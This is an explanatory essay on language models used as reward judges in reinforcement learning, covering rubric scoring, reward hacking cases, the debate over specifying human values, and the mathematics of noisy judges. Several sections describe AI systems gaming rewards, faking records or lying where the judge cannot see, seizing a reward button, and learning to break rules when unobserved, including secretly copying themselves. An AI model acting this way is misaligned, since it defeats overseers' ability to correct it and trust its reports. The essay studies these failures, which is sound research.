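# Language models as judges of objectives that are hard to write down, and how such judges fail

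## How a language model can stand in for a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. A reward function for chess is easy to write because the rules of the game determine who has won. But nobody has a formula for most of what people want from an assistant, such as a helpful answer or a fair compromise. One alternative is to describe the aim in ordinary language and have a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, give the score. A language model used this way is called a judge, and some judges take images as well as text. Whether a judge can replace a reward function depends on how training uses the score and what happens when the score is wrong.

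### The training loop

The system being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing what to say or do in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a user's message and the choice is a reply.

1. The policy produces several replies to the same message. They differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random.
2. A program, a model or a person scores each reply.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group. It then adjusts the policy so that replies above the average become more likely and replies below it less likely.
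4. The next round begins from the adjusted policy.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 7 billion parameters this way on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored them. Training ran for 300 steps.

Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the best reply gets a push of +0.4 and the worst a push of −0.4. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the update as the average over replies of

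(R(s, a) − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the message, a is the reply, R is the score, and b is the group's average score. π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the reply, and the last factor is the change to the policy that would raise that probability.

The user's wishes and the truth of the reply can affect the update only through R. If the worst reply had received the score of 0.9, the same arithmetic would have made that reply more common. Random scoring errors tend to cancel over many rounds, but an error that correlates with a feature of the reply, such as its length, pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

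Many developers add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, hoping to keep the policy where the scores are reliable. The penalty also slows learning, and Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks where code checks the answer.

### A formula for "polite and useful"

Take the instruction "give a polite and useful reply", and a customer who writes to a shop that a new kettle has arrived broken. A programmer might award one point for each "please", "thank you", "thanks" or "sorry". Consider two replies:

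- **Reply A:** "Sorry about that. Send us a photo and your order number, and a new kettle will go out today."
- **Reply B:** "Thank you so much for writing! We are so sorry. Please accept our thanks, and have a lovely day."

Reply A scores 1 and Reply B scores 4, so training moves the policy towards Reply B and then towards replies with even more courtesies. The programmer can cap the count at three and require the word "kettle", but the policy then learns to write three courtesies and the word "kettle". Each patch captures a little more of what a good reply looks like, but the score still doesn't measure whether the customer gets a kettle.

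Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried a reward much like this in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They trained chatbots on a weighted sum of eight measurements, including positive sentiment, laughter from the user and lack of repetition. One term added 0.5 if the bot's reply contained a question word and another 0.5 if it contained a question mark. A bot trained by a standard method, without safeguards, produced little except questions, including "where did you say to me?" The grammar was garbled partly because the bot learned from a fixed set of old conversations and could not try out new replies. The researchers also counted courteous phrases, but only to measure the finished bots, which had become politer and more cheerful. In the main comparison, people rated the best of the trained bots at 2.23 out of 7 for quality, against 2.65 for the model without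 this training. The gap is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that the formula had captured good conversation.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the courtesy counter, in a system that names emotions in its own words. The reward counted how many of those words matched a reference list and ignored synonyms. Extra words were not penalized and raised the chance of a match, so the system began to write long outputs full of emotion words, and the researchers had to add a length penalty.

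Newer models do the same with more careful checks. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an extra condition that code can test, such as including exactly five numbers. One strong model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, met that condition with the reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. When they used such checks as the reward for five smaller models, the average score for meeting conditions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but the average quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. A language model rated the quality, so this evidence against code checks also depends on trusting a judge.

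Code still works well as a reward when the property it checks is very close to the property people want, such as the correctness of the final answer to a sum.

### Three sources of a reward

One source of reward is the hand-written reward, which is code that a person wrote. Ackermann and colleagues name two other sources for language models, a judge and a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

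To build a reward model, developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a model to give each reply a number R, on the assumption that people prefer reply a₁ to reply a₀ with probability

σ(R(a₁) − R(a₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When two replies have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either. When one scores 1 point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time, and when it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Nobody has to define politeness. The drawback is that the model learns whatever happened to accompany people's choices.

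*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a related reward model, fitted to the "love" reactions that users attach to a chatbot's messages. Users tend to react this way at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a "love" reaction. A chatbot trained heavily on this reward raised its share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations said it at every turn. A reward that favours particular words does not always make the output worse. In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018), the reward came from a model trained to recognise politeness, which gave higher scores to replies with words such as "sir" and "sorry". Human raters still found the resulting replies more polite and no worse as dialogue.

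The designer sets up a judge by writing a prompt, without training the model further. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as a reward in negotiation games, with a prompt made of four parts: the task, the user's objective, a record of what the policy did, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. For the kettle, the prompt would explain that an assistant answers customers of an online shop, state that a good reply is polite and solves the customer's problem, give the complaint and the reply, and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. A few lines of code then turn the rating into a number between 0 and 1.

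A competent judge should put Reply A well above Reply B, even though no one has told it that photos and order numbers matter. This is useful because the designer no longer has to define usefulness and can rely on what the judge learned about it from a great deal of human writing.

### Four uses of a language model

"Using a language model for the reward" can mean several different arrangements, and they fail in different places.

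**Scoring directly.** The judge rates each reply as a whole. The prompt can be very short. In one that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge rates overall quality from 1 to 10, and only the two ends of the scale are defined, as "very poor" and "excellent".

A language model can judge a reply against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written in words. The model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score.

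**Labelling pairs.** The judge replaces the people who compare replies, and developers fit a reward model to its choices. The judge may choose according to a constitution, a written statement of principles. Developers then train the policy against the reward model, without using the judge directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model approximates the judge's choices, which themselves only approximate human values, so it also reproduces the judge's blind spots.

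**Writing reward code.** The language model writes a program, which then scores the policy without the language model. The program takes little compute to run, and a person can inspect it. But it responds only to what it measures. If the model writes a courtesy counter, training on it will have the same result as training on the human programmer's counter.

A judge that scores replies directly or with a rubric evaluates every reply the policy produces during training, including kinds that no designer foresaw. It can therefore catch a new way of exploiting the reward, but if it misses one, it can reward it thousands of times.

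### How a rubric becomes a number

Gunjal and colleagues define the reward from a rubric of k criteria as the weighted share that the reply meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion. Each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a long rubric does not pay more than a short one. For the kettle, three criteria might be:

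| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to get a replacement or refund | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Is courteous | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when the customer can expect it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **3/10 = 0.3** |

If the judge mistook "have a lovely day" for a statement about timing, Reply B's score would rise to 5/10. This would be a false positive, in which the judge accepts a bad answer on some point. The rubric can also be at fault even when the judge applies it perfectly. If the shop has no kettles left, Reply A makes a false promise but still earns 1.0, because no criterion covers stock.

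Designers can also write criteria for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives these criteria negative weights and credits a reply for avoiding the faults. If a fourth criterion, "promises something the shop cannot supply", had weight −2, Reply A would earn its 10 points but not the 2 for avoiding the fault, so it would score 10/12, or about 0.83. This criterion helps only if the judge can see the stock list.

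The rubrics that researchers train on are more specific. One medical question in the set from Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric gives weight 5 to applying the correct formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and 2 to interpreting one of the blood values. Language models wrote the rubrics in this set from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. With 16 answers per question, a judge that judges each criterion separately must give about 120 verdicts per question. Mahmoud and colleagues save effort by asking for all the verdicts on an answer at once.

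Adding up points is the usual way to combine verdicts, but there are others. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, much as some school examinations do with right and wrong answers. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating. This did best overall, with relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is itself marked by rubric, which may favor a model trained on rubrics.

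### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the example, they want customers with broken kettles to receive courteous and effective help. The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on instead. The courtesy count, the reward model's number, the judge's rating and the rubric's weighted share are all proxy rewards, although using a language model may provide a much better one.

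Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the intended objective stalls or gets worse. The training loop alone can produce it, even if the policy has no intentions and no concept of a judge. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists "politeness inflation" as a typical form. Deferential answers tend to score highly, and deference is easier to produce than a better answer, so training makes the policy more deferential.

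An incomplete proxy does not always lead to trouble. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy is hackable if it can rank one behavior above another that the owner values more. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2), so the robot could raise its score by doing less of what the owner wants. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom allows no such reversal, although it still ignores the kitchen.

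*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome, and counts a policy as hacking only if it ends up worse on the true objective than the policy it started from. For example, a chatbot that becomes more useful during one month of training and only more flattering during the next has hacked its reward in the broad sense, but not under this stricter definition if it is still better than when it began.

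### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether judges work, and each has limits. Philosophers can argue about whether a model that understands a concept such as fairness is therefore safe to optimise against, but argument cannot establish an error rate. Mathematical results give conditions under which optimising an imperfect score helps or harms, but they apply only as far as their assumptions hold. Researchers can also train policies on a judge, on a hand-written reward or on broad written principles and compare how well they do, but the results cover only the tasks tested.

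Tests on fixed answers measure a judge's accuracy on text from before any policy has adapted to it. The judge may be far less accurate late in training. To check whether gains in the proxy reward are real during training, researchers use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or panel that plays no part in the reward. The reference judge also makes mistakes. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know exactly where the flaw is and can see whether the policy finds it, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Observing models trained at AI companies shows what happens at full scale, but outsiders can seldom isolate the cause and often depend on the company's own account.

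## The argument over whether understanding human concepts is enough

A designer who uses a language model as a judge does not have to define usefulness or fairness, because the model has already learned a good deal about both from human writing. Writers on AI safety were arguing about how to tell a machine what people want long before such models existed. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions, they disagreed about whether it had solved part of the problem.

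### A wish that leaves things out

The older side of the argument starts from a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

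If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck. You also care whether the fire burns her, whether the rescue terrifies her, and whether anyone else dies in it. You would give up the family dog to save her, but would rather not. Each patch adds one more of your judgements to the wish, and the list has no obvious end. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

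The Outcome Pump has no mind or ill will. It selects futures by a score, much as the training loop selects replies. The device also has a regret button, and it avoids nearly every future in which the user presses that button. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. That future still meets the device's criteria because the button was never pressed.

The story's argument is that a short formula for scoring outcomes will eventually give a high score to something terrible. People value many things, and which of them are at stake depends on how a goal is reached. Nobody can foresee every way a powerful system might reach a goal, and if the score omits something people value, the system isn't rewarded for protecting it.

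How soon an incomplete objective causes harm depends on what the system can do. The cleaning robot described by Skalse and colleagues could safely ignore the kitchen because it had so few options that none could earn more reward while being worse by the true objective. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. If a chatbot can only write to customers and its reward counts courtesies, the worst result is an annoyed customer. Yudkowsky's hypothetical Outcome Pump, by contrast, can bring about almost anything physics allows.

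Yudkowsky measures the difficulty of writing down an objective by its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest description that reproduces every judgement you would make. He says this length is finite but not small. Using a language model as a judge doesn't shorten it. The prompt "rate this reply for helpfulness" is short only because a model with billions of parameters interprets it.

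### Barnett's case that specifying values has become easier

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem much easier. He distinguished understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them.

An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of, even if it withholds that knowledge or lies about it. Developers have specified human values if they have a usable function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI cares about human values if it acts to bring about good outcomes. In the broken kettle example, a model that understands can predict that the customer wants a replacement. The shop has a specification if it can submit any reply and get back a reliable score. The system that writes the replies cares if it tries to get the customer a kettle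 even when its replies aren't being scored.

Barnett's argument runs as follows:

1. People at MIRI used to expect difficulty both in specifying human values and in getting an AI to care about them.
2. An adequate specification has to match the judgement of an ordinary person. It doesn't have to be perfect.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person.
4. It does so openly, in text, so people can ask it about an outcome and use the answer.
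5. So specifying human values is easier than people at MIRI expected.

He did not claim that anyone had solved the problem of getting an AI to care.

Barnett based the historical premise partly on a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett supported the claim that an ordinary person's judgement is good enough by pointing to Yudkowsky's own story, where the judgements missing from the wish are those of the person making it.

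A year later, Barnett stood by the argument but regretted some careless wording. Restating his main point, he wrote that around 2015 many people who worried about AI pictured a system that would carry out an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

His proposal is close to what a judge does in training. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". But his evidence that the answers are good enough is mostly the experience of talking to GPT-4, which can't establish an error rate. The judge also evaluates a description of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. In the kettle example, the judge's input includes a promise of a new kettle but not whether one arrives. A policy that writes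 the description can improve it without improving the outcome.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares replied

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He was concerned with what the AI would prefer, since an AI can learn to predict what people value without coming to value it itself. Barnett replied that he agreed about prediction and had been writing about specification. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, explaining that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want. One reader who reviewed the dispute found this explanation implausible and continued to read the essay as a parable about AI.

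When the two men resumed the exchange later that year, Yudkowsky did address specification. He wrote that even a perfect evaluating function has to exist physically somewhere, such as in a person who presses a button. An AI that experiments to learn what controls the button, he argued, will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett answered that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that developers can use other tools to help them evaluate and monitor. He expected supervisors to stay in control.

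For a judge, this depends on what the policy can affect. A chatbot in a closed training loop can't tamper with the computer that stores its scores, but it can still write a reply that persuades the judge of something false. An agent with access to files and the internet has more of the options that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Another defender of the MIRI view argued that it is much harder to make an AI care about human values than understand them, because contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not preferences. An AI that reasons badly about astrophysics will probably reason badly about economics too, and its failures will show, but an AI that puts no value on human welfare can be excellent at both. A critic objected that developers decide what training corrects. If half the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers the model's score as much as a false belief does. The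 defender replied that training rewards depend only on conduct. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that behaving well will help it do so would score as well as an AI that wants to behave well, so training would not favour one over the other.

The same discussion produced two arguments from complexity, and a judge helps only with the first. That argument is that complex values are harder to specify, but "ask the model what is good" is a short instruction however complicated goodness is. The second argument is that developers can't steer an AI's values at all and that training left to itself favours simple goals, so human values won't turn up by luck. One participant pointed out that this argument hardly depends on complexity. If a set of values takes N bits to write down, a random string of that length has a one in 2ᴺ chance of matching it. At 100 bits, about a dozen typed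 letters, the odds are around one in 10³⁰. Luck would miss even fairly simple values, so the question is how well training can steer an AI's values.

A short instruction is not worth much by itself. Another participant remarked that it is also a short instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers what is good. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model can take in the whole situation and be part of the system that makes the decision.

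Soares wrote that the hard part of specification had always been singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than working out that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does would reveal such concepts. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could single them out. Soares said no, at least not directly and not in a form that anyone could give to a superintelligent optimiser. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by directing the AI towards whatever they would conclude after long thought. But the AI would have to consult the right thinker. If it consulted GPT's model of a person instead, small flaws in the model's philosophical reasoning could grow into large differences in the result.

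Soares concedes more to Barnett than the tone of their exchange suggests. He wrote that learning values is not all that hard if indirection works, and that most of the difficulty is in aiming an AI at anything at all. He and Barnett disagree mainly about how much pressure a specification must withstand to count as one.

### What people say and what they would say after reflection

One reader who had read the whole thread thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when you ask what they value or what they would do in a given situation. The MIRI writers meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. You can get the first from GPT-4 or a stranger, but the second requires new moral ideas, which the reader guessed would be as hard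 to come up with as new scientific ideas and far beyond GPT-4. Models have since produced original mathematics, so difficulty is a weaker objection than it was in 2023. But a proof checker can verify a proof, and nothing comparable exists for moral reflection.

Barnett agreed that the most ambitious version of the problem involved reflective values. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AIs built for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had said that even those were hard to specify. For a limited task, it may be enough to know what people say now, without knowing what they would conclude after long reflection. Getting a judge to score outcomes for being "good for humanity" is harder, because people's present opinions could differ from their considered ones in exactly the cases that matter.

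The same confusion extends to research on aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes this research for rarely trying to define values and often assuming that a system can learn them by watching what people do. The problem also affects language models used as judges. If the prompt asks which reply is fairer without saying whose idea of fairness applies, the model has to pick one.

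*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the separation of understanding from caring, at least for language models. On this account, a language model picks each step of an answer because it seems plausible or relevant in context, rather than first gathering facts and then consulting a separate goal. The human writing it learned from has shaped what seems plausible. A model asked to make paperclips cheaply might look into new materials and molecular techniques, but the values implicit in that writing would filter every step of the plan, so turning the Earth into paperclips would not come up as a sensible next step.

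This explains fairly well why chatbots don't behave like the Outcome Pump. It is less reassuring about a policy in training, because the reward can also make high-scoring replies more common, whether or not a person would naturally write them. The bots that Jaques and colleagues trained had also learned from human conversation, but they ended up asking garbled questions.

Vojta Kovařík, another participant in the 2023 discussion, took a position between the two camps. He wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the aim was always for powerful AIs to care robustly, meaning with no conflicting concerns, with correct generalisation, and without breaking down under much stronger optimisation. He said he would revise his view if developers could make models that users can't talk out of their rules, without additional filtering of inputs or outputs.

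### A tree and what people call a tree

Even if a model answers honestly and knows what people think, the concept it has learned may be slightly the wrong one. Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, explains this with trees. His argument is roughly:

1. A model that predicts human writing benefits from learning the procedure by which people decide that something is a tree.
2. A good enough fake can fool that procedure.
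3. Where the fake fools people, the model predicts them better by following their mistake than by knowing the truth.
4. So if you optimise for what the model has learned to call a tree, you may get things that people would mistake for trees.

Telling the model that you mean a real tree doesn't help, because the model interprets "real" the same way it interprets "tree". In Gao's words, natural language "just passes the buck". One commenter expected models to learn the right connection between words and things once people gave them feedback on actions in the real world. Gao replied that the feedback would come from the same fallible people. An AI could cut the tree down, replace it with a papier-mâché copy and still get the highest rating.

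Gao's model has learned exactly what its data contained, so more data from people who make the same mistake will only reinforce it. More varied data would have fixed the different failure in an old story about neural networks, which Yudkowsky retells in *Magical Categories* (2008) while admitting that he never found its source. In the story, Army researchers train a network to separate 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks from 50 of empty forest, and it succeeds by learning to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

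Human writing contains many corrections, which weakens the argument. People write about forged paintings after somebody exposes them, and botanists write about plants that look like trees but aren't. To predict such text, a model needs some idea of the difference between how a thing looked and what it turned out to be. The concern is strongest for errors that nobody discovers, and a system under training might well produce some of those.

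Gao also considers what people would call a tree if they kept improving their understanding, for instance by studying biology. That is closer to what they are trying to refer to. But their usage might never settle, or might settle on something else, and knowing where it would end up is much less useful for predicting what people say today.

The problem is sharper in research on eliciting latent knowledge, which studies how to get a model to report information that it has and its trainers lack. In one example, a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. To predict well, it has to infer what is happening in the vault, including things the camera doesn't reveal. Developers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" One kind of reporter answers from the predictor's information about the vault. Another answers according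 to what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief has taken the diamond and stuck a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first answers no and the second answers yes. But developers can only train on cases where they know the answer, and the two kinds agree in nearly all of those, so training does little to favor the truthful one.

A judge can have the same fault. Suppose the policy reports that it has sent the new kettle and attaches a convincing but false dispatch record. The judge may have detected signs that the record is false, such as an impossible time, but if it learned to give the verdict a typical human reader would give, it will still pass the reply.

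Gao credits Collin Burns with an argument that "just tell me the truth" is, in one sense, a simple request. A fairly short list of answers to questions beyond human knowledge would single out the truthful reporter, because a reporter that imitates people would get them wrong. Gao's example of such a question, in 2023, was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But Gao doubts that a short description makes the truthful reporter easy to find, since the description may hide an enormous amount of computation. He compares the model to a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene. The person may understand that you want to know what is happening in the scene, but still has to work it out from the molecules.

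### Concepts that any good learner might share

Gao takes seriously the more hopeful possibility that some concepts are so useful for understanding the world that any capable learner will form them. John Wentworth developed this idea in "Alignment by Default" (2020). If human values are such a concept, a system that learns to predict the world will represent them without anyone spelling them out. Developers might then need only a modest amount of imperfect data to direct the system towards a concept it already has.

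Wentworth also described a major obstacle in "The Pointers Problem" (2020). People care about things in their own picture of the world, not only about what they see and hear. For example, you may want a friend abroad to be happy even on days when you have no news. To act on that wish, an AI has to find whatever in its own picture of the world corresponds to your friend's happiness. Sometimes there may be no match. A person may want to keep a grandmother's ghost content, but an AI that knows there are no ghosts has nothing in its picture that corresponds to the ghost. Wentworth later called the post his best attempt at explaining the idea, but still "mediocre".

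Language models may well share the human concept of a tree, because biology gives trees fairly firm boundaries whatever people think. Nothing outside human life sets such boundaries for "a fair compromise", although learning that concept would help any system that predicts people. Gao wrote that a good part of his remaining optimism rested on shared concepts, but he expected the concepts of very capable systems to become less like human ones. Even if the model has the right concept, developers still have to make sure that the judge's score depends on it and not on what a person would believe.

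A commenter on Gao's post asked whether any of this matters if developers only want an honest assistant that accepts correction and helps them build a safer successor. Ordinary human concepts can be fooled, but they may be good enough for that goal if nobody optimises very hard against them. Gao found this plausible. He had been thinking about extremely superhuman systems, and was rejecting the claim that having human concepts somewhere inside one is enough for things to go well.

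*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also lowers the requirement. An AI needs to turn down the opportunities for dangerous behaviour that it actually meets, and it may not need to want the same future as people do, or even to have especially human motives. A judge that reliably recognised dangerous behaviour could be useful in training even if its idea of a good future was poor. But it would have to recognise the behaviour even when the AI being trained had some incentive to disguise it.

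Gao and his commenter nearly agree that a human-level concept can withstand some optimisation but may fail under a great deal. How much it can withstand is partly a mathematical question, and words like "hard" and "very hard" are too imprecise to answer it.

### Rewards that teach a system not to get caught

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that a better understanding of human concepts would not solve one problem with rewards that depend only on what a system visibly does and on the results. He called such rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts. A judge that reads replies gives this kind of reward, however well it understands the replies.

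1. A reward based on visible behaviour will sometimes miss misconduct.
2. "Don't break the rules" then predicts the reward less well than "don't get caught breaking the rules".
3. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reliably leads to reward.
4. So the system comes to favour breaking rules when it can get away with it, and a sufficiently capable system will extend this to serious matters, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet.

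The kettle shop shows how the early steps could work. Suppose there are no kettles left. An honest reply scores 0.8, because the customer doesn't get what they asked for. A false promise scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not, and the judge catches 95% of false promises. A policy that always makes the promise averages 0.05, so training will eliminate it. But suppose the missed 5% all come from conversations in which the judge can't see the stock list, and the policy can identify those conversations. A policy that lies only in them and is honest in the rest averages 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 it would get by always being honest.

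With these numbers, the judge's overall accuracy matters less than whether the policy can recognise the cases the judge gets wrong. The lie also has to score higher than an honest reply, which it wouldn't if the shop gave full marks for honesty when stock ran out. And the policy in this example has only learned to make promises when the stock list is missing. Byrnes's argument requires it to form the broader idea of getting away with things and then apply that idea in new situations, and much of the disagreement is about that step.

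One objection Byrnes considered is that developers can set traps, giving the system fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. He thought this would mostly teach the system to spot traps, and compared it to a prisoner whom guards have caught escaping several times. The prisoner still wants to leave, and would if a riot left the gate open. Another objection is that plain honesty is a simpler rule than honesty with exceptions, so training should favor it. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning systems easily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, a system that plays *Pac-Man* learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

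Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the overseers only have to be good enough that the system in training can't systematically exploit them, which is still demanding but much less so than being perfect. He accused Byrnes of assuming that the misbehaving AI would have perfect abilities while any AI helping the overseers would be full of weaknesses. Developers could also work up in stages, with people they trust overseeing the first assistant and each trustworthy assistant helping to oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to what he had written and revised the passage, though he doubted for other reasons that the approach would work.

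Shah also pointed out that rewards usually cover a short stretch of activity. A scheme to gain power that succeeds next year gets no reward in a training episode that ends today, so he thought Byrnes could claim only that the outcome might happen. Byrnes answered that people make plans much longer than anything they have received feedback on, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who had a thirty-year career plan.

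The argument applies only in part to the judges that developers use now. Byrnes was thinking mainly of future AI that learns and plans somewhat as a brain does. He extended the argument to language models only if they get most of their ability from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text, and he did not think the models of 2025 did. He wrote that training those models too hard on a flawed reward tends to produce harmless nonsense such as "bean bean bean". He was more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, since models trained that way had already lied and cheated. For a policy trained against a judge for a few hundred steps, the kettle example is a more realistic prediction than a secret plot. The larger claim becomes more plausible as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, and researchers have begun to measure how far trained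 models act on beliefs about their graders.

A designer can close particular gaps by giving the judge the stock list, the dispatch system's own records and the policy's written reasoning, but the judge still sees only what the policy writes and does. Byrnes suggested looking into rewards that depend partly on what is going on inside the system, as he believes human social instincts do. A commenter replied that a capable system might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too, and would then still follow the rules unless it could get away with breaking them. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that at least some rewards of that kind have the same problem.

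## What mathematics says about optimising an imperfect judge

Some of a judge's mistakes only slow training down, while others give the policy something easier to produce than a good answer. To tell them apart, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

score = intended quality + bias + noise

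Bias is the average amount by which the judge overrates or underrates a given kind of reply. Noise is the rest of the error, which is unpredictable and averages zero for that kind of reply.

Suppose a judge overrates long replies by 0.1, and each score has noise of typical size 0.3. On a single reply, the noise hides the bias. But the noise in an average of n scores has a typical size of 0.3/√n, so over 10,000 replies it shrinks to 0.003 while the bias stays at 0.1. Training works like this average, because each reply changes the policy only a little and the small changes add up.

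A bias that is the same for every reply does no harm, because it raises the group's average by as much as it raises each score, and the training loop subtracts that average from each score. The harmful biases are those that differ between replies the policy could write. In these terms, reward hacking is under way when average bias is rising and average quality is not.

### How random mistakes scale the learning signal

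The effect of random errors is easiest to calculate when the judge only accepts or rejects. Let a be the false positive rate, the chance that the judge accepts a bad answer, and b the false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a good one. Acceptance scores 1 and rejection 0. Bad answers then score a on average, and good answers score 1 − b. If truth is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, a single line covers both cases:

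E[score | truth] = a + (1 − a − b) × truth

The left side means the average score of answers with that truth value. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, bad answers average 0.2 and good ones 0.9, a difference of 0.7. If half the answers in a group are good, the group averages 0.55, so good answers score on average 0.35 above the group average and bad ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect judge, both gaps would be 0.5, so the imperfect judge's update points in the same direction but is only 70% as large.

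*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that this scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's average score. Many algorithms also divide by the spread of the group's scores, which adds another factor.

A judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so the factor is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. If the judge accepts 60% of bad answers but 50% of good ones, the factor is −0.1 and training makes bad answers more common.

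Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this through a whole training run. They write J for 1 − a − b and describe how the share p of bad answers to a prompt changes over time:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines whether p, the share of bad answers, rises or falls. When J is above zero, p falls towards zero, and noise affects only how long that takes. But if the policy never produces a good answer to a prompt, p stays at 1 because there is nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

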